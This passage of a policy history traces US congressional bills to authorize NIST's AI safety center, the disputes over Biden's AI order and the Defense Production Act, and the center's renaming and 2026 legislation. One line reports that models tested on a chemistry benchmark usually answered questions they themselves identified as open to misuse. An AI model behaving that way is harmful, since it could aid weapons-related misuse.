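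The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), would have kept the center close to the kind of agency Lucas had praised. It gave the center no power to regulate or to demand data from companies. Government agencies could not have used information a company shared with the center to regulate that company. NIST would have had to send Congress a yearly report on the center's budget and goals, and the center would have closed after six years unless Congress renewed it.

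Some provisions also addressed concerns in the December letter. The center's staff would have had to follow federal rules on scientific integrity, and outsiders could have reported violations anonymously. But the bill as introduced did not require open competition for research grants. It also described the center's work as part of NIST's existing mission and directed the agency to avoid duplicating laboratory activities "authorized under section 22A." The sponsors evidently believed that NIST already had legal authority for much of its work on AI safety.

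The main disagreement was about money. The bill authorized $10 million for fiscal year 2025, a quarter of what NIST wanted for the institute. Stevens proposed an amendment to remove the limit. She told the committee that Britain had put more than $100 million into its institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million, but she did not say how many years either sum covered. She then withdrew the amendment to avoid holding up the bill.

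Lucas thanked her and defended the limit, saying that $10 million a year was "more than enough to do its work at the present time" and that removing the limit would amount to "a blank check." He was right that the amount matched what Congress had allowed for the institute in 2024. A higher limit would not have provided any money by itself. He also offered to keep discussing the amount.

His other argument was much weaker. Lucas told the committee that NIST had spent $5 million on all its AI work in fiscal year 2024, so the bill's $10 million for the center would be twice that amount. NIST's budget submission listed $35 million for its existing AI work, seven times Lucas's figure. By that measure, the center would have received less than a third of what NIST was already spending on AI. Lucas may have had a narrower program in mind, but he presented the $5 million as the total.

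The bill had support from companies whose AI systems the center would have tested. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the bill's supporters. After the November election, groups representing these and other technology companies were still pressing Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*.

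AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, a record of the bill's progress, lists no action after the committee's vote, and the bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. This left the institute without a law of its own, and the House Science Committee was still working on one for the institute's successor in June 2026.

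## How other Republicans responded, and what became of the order and the institute

Other prominent Republicans criticized parts of Biden's order that had little to do with NIST. At a hearing on November 14, 2023, two weeks after the signing, Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a "light touch and market-driven approach" with clear guidance for industry, according to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce Chair Critiques Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023). She agreed with Biden that Congress should pass a data privacy law, but was concerned that his order placed "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens" on AI development. Companies were free to ignore NIST's guidance, so her complaint applies mainly to other parts of the order, above all the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report to the Commerce Department.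 Doris Matsui of California, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the hearing, welcomed the order's transparency requirements for developers.

Nancy Mace of South Carolina went further, calling Biden's use of the Defense Production Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal" at a hearing she held on March 21, 2024 (House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). She chaired a subcommittee of the Oversight Committee, whose chairman, Comer, had joined Lucas in criticizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Mace feared that new developers would leave the country to avoid sharing valuable data. She doubted that the Commerce Department could protect the data, since hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. But she was glad that Biden wanted to strengthen the government's AI workforce and make it easier for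 agencies to buy AI from private companies.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposed the order. But Todd Young, Mike Rounds and Obernolte asked appropriators in early 2024 to fund the AI Safety Institute. They supported the institute's testing work, but not necessarily the rest of the order.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act early in the Korean War so that industry could supply what the military needed, and presidents have since used it for many other purposes. In its story on Mace's hearing, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Biden had already used the act to increase vaccine production, ease a shortage of baby formula and promote renewable energy. He used it in the AI order to get information about models that companies were already eager to build, rather than to increase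 production.

Neil Chilson, who led AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, gave the most detailed argument against the requirement. He told the subcommittee that the act deals with threats to industry's ability to supply what national defense needs. He saw no such threat because the United States led the world in AI. Even if the supply had been at risk, he said, reports to the government would not have increased it. He added that a president cannot use the act to preempt Congress, which was then considering 28 bills on AI. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order told companies to produce, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

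Thierer (2024), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, made a similar case on behalf of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He wrote that Biden had turned a law for encouraging production into a way to restrain some kinds of innovation. Thierer cited a letter that 20 state attorneys general, led by Utah's, had sent to the Commerce Department in February. The attorneys general objected that the order was about regulating a technology, not producing anything. Mace relied on the same letter when she called the requirement illegal.

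The Democrats at the hearing defended Biden mostly by pointing to Congress's failure to legislate. Gerald Connolly of Virginia said that none of the 28 bills had become law and that the president had an obligation to deal with something so urgent. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democrats had invited, also said that Biden had invoked the act because Congress had not legislated. This argument is reasonable politically but weak legally, because if Congress had never given presidents this power, its slowness in 2024 did not give it to Biden. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, replied in much the same way, though he conceded that Congress needed to "get our act together."

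A better legal defense rests on the wording of the order and the act. Biden wrote that the reports would help ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for national defense. The armed forces cannot count on a model that fails dangerously or that a rival can steal, however many models companies produce. Section 705 of the act also lets a president demand reports and records needed to administer the act, and the Commerce Department has long used this power for mandatory surveys of industries that matter to defense. Burchett asked whether anyone had used the act to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production, and Thierer replied that he was not aware of it. The Commerce Department's surveys are an example, although officials generally use them to find weaknesses in supply.

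The legal question is whether safety test results count as information about industrial supply. If an unreliable model is a supply problem, Biden was asking for an unusual version of an old kind of survey; otherwise, he was using a production law to supervise a technology that Congress had not decided to supervise. Chilson also warned that the order set no limit on using the act this way, so a later president could demand similar reports from another industry. His objection is stronger against the open-ended duty to keep reporting than against the government's power to ask questions at all. No court appears to have settled the matter while the order was in force.

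Some critics overstated what the order required. Mace said companies would have to share the "crown jewel secrets" of their AI systems with the government every day. Companies had to report regularly on how they protected their models' parameters, but did not have to hand the parameters over. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said companies would have to submit to "government-run red teaming," but companies had to report test results, and the order did not put the government in charge of the tests. Chilson complained that the order's definition of AI covered everyday software, but Biden had taken that definition from the law Congress passed in 2020.

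The worry about penalties was better founded. Timmons asked whether executives could go to jail for failing to report, and Turner Lee agreed that the government needed to clarify how it would enforce the requirement. Chilson thought some companies might keep their models below the reporting threshold to avoid the rules. That would have been a drawback, but only for the few developers training models near that size.

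None of these arguments cast much doubt on NIST's power to write voluntary guidance. A court could have struck down the reporting requirement without affecting NIST's work, which relied on other laws. Even Thierer, who thought the order threatened innovation, called some of its other provisions "more reasonable" and praised NIST for helping developers manage risks flexibly through its AI Risk Management Framework. At the hearing, Connolly quoted a witness Republicans had previously called, who wanted the government to base its handling of AI risks on the framework.

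### Lucas's place among the critics

Lucas had praised the framework for similar reasons, and he shared McMorris Rodgers's general dislike of regulation. But while she and Mace were mainly concerned about the companies' reporting duties, his criticism of the work under Biden's order focused on whether NIST had the time and resources to do it well and whether the agency was choosing its research partners openly.

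Mace challenged Biden's power to impose those duties. Lucas was silent about the Defense Production Act, but he may simply have focused on the agency his committee oversaw. He could have agreed with Mace and still wanted NIST to write good guidance, so his silence isn't evidence that he thought Biden had used the act lawfully.

Obernolte's position was closer to Lucas's than Mace's was. He signed the December 2023 letter criticizing NIST's grant plans, then requested funding for the institute and wrote the bill to replace the institute. He evidently saw no conflict between demanding better science from it and funding more of that science. Young and Rounds also supported the funding but had not joined the House members' complaint about the grants.

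### Revocation and a new name

The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which it said was dangerous and hindered innovation. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Ten months earlier, Thierer had reminded Congress that a different president could change an executive order "with the stroke of a pen," and had urged members to legislate instead.

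Trump's decision ended Biden's instructions to NIST and removed the order's demand for company reports. It did not erase the guidance NIST had already published or close the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had announced separately. In February 2025 the institute announced its partnership with Scale, under an agreement that allows the government and a company to do joint research, according to FedScoop. The government chose chemistry as the first subject. Scale later tested about 30 leading models on the resulting benchmark of 600 questions. The models generally got about half right, and the best got about two-thirds. They usually answered even when they identified the information as open to misuse.

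In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration dropped the word "safety" and focused more on national security and competition with China, but the center kept testing advanced models. At a hearing in January 2026, Obernolte called the center a "critical hub for technical AI expertise" and praised its report on the security implications of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

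The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave the center some of the same work Biden's administration had wanted it to do, including evaluating the most advanced models and developing standards. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who succeeded Lucas as chairman, said at the January hearing that the plan also gave the center and the Department of Homeland Security a part in protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. Trump's advisers told NIST in the plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI Risk Management Framework, but they kept the voluntary approach that Lucas had admired.

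They were less supportive of NIST as a whole. Trump's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 would have cut the agency by 28%, according to *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy* (McKenzie, 2026). Stevens told the January hearing that the cut amounted to $325 million and would eliminate 500 jobs in NIST's laboratory programs. Congress largely rejected such cuts. In January, the House passed spending bills that would keep NIST's funding stable or increase it, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Lucas had worried in 2024 that Biden's assignments would stretch NIST too thin. Trump revoked those assignments, but his proposed cuts could also have strained the agency.

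Congress allowed the center up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The ceiling was the same in 2024, when the institute was just starting.

### The 2026 bill to make the center permanent

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee again tried to establish the center in law, voting 29 to 0 for Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the text before the committee's amendments, resembles the bill Lucas supported in 2024, with more money and more attention to national security.

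| | 2024 bill | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the center | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
| Spending ceiling | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 | $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 |
| Closing date, unless Congress acts | After six years | After five years |
| Power to regulate companies | None | None |
| Committee vote | Voice vote | 29 to 0 |

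Under the 2026 bill, companies could agree to let the center test their most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and some of the tests could be classified. The center would also evaluate models from China and other foreign adversaries. As in 2024, governments could not regulate companies using information those companies had shared with the center. The Commerce Secretary could study whether to move the center out of NIST. Moving it might address Lucas's earlier concern that AI work would distract the agency from its core programs, but it could also separate the center from NIST's measurement experts, who were one reason to put it there.

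Committee members thought the center needed more than the bill offered. Obernolte called his bill's $20 million "insufficient" for the center's many duties and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts hired under special pay rules. Babin supported raising that limit. In his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee, he said the right amount might be higher than the amendments proposed, but he did not want a dispute over money to endanger the bill.

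Less than two years after Lucas defended a $10 million limit before the same committee, his successor was open to more than ten times that amount. Republicans may have found it easier to support more funding once Trump controlled the center, but AI models had also become much more capable, so the center had more to test.

According to the House Science Committee, members also expanded the center's work to include standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their results, and a review of trends in AI systems that do AI research. These additions worsen the mismatch between the center's duties and its funding, the same kind of mismatch that was Lucas's main complaint about Biden's order. Foushee also proposed assessments of AI's safety for children but withdrew the proposal.

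In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a much broader bill that would also authorize the higher amount, $100 million a year, for the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would override many state AI laws. Congress had twice dropped similar proposals because members of both parties opposed them, so including the center in the broader bill could make the center harder to establish by law.

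Lucas appears to have made no public statement about the order's revocation, the renaming or the 2026 bill, so his position on them is unclear. He was not among the five members who introduced the narrower bill on June 18, according to the U.S. House of Representatives. The committee published the vote totals without members' names.

By late October 2026 the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change was probably due to Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence," which Trump signed on September 29. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, gives the order as the reason for NASA's own new wording. NIST was using the center's new initials that month. If Congress passed Obernolte's bill as the committee approved it, the center would have to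 change its name once more, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Lofgren's 2024 warning that a new name could cause confusion now looks fair.

As of November 18, 2026, AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the bill after the committee's vote. The bill will expire, as the 2024 bill did, unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.
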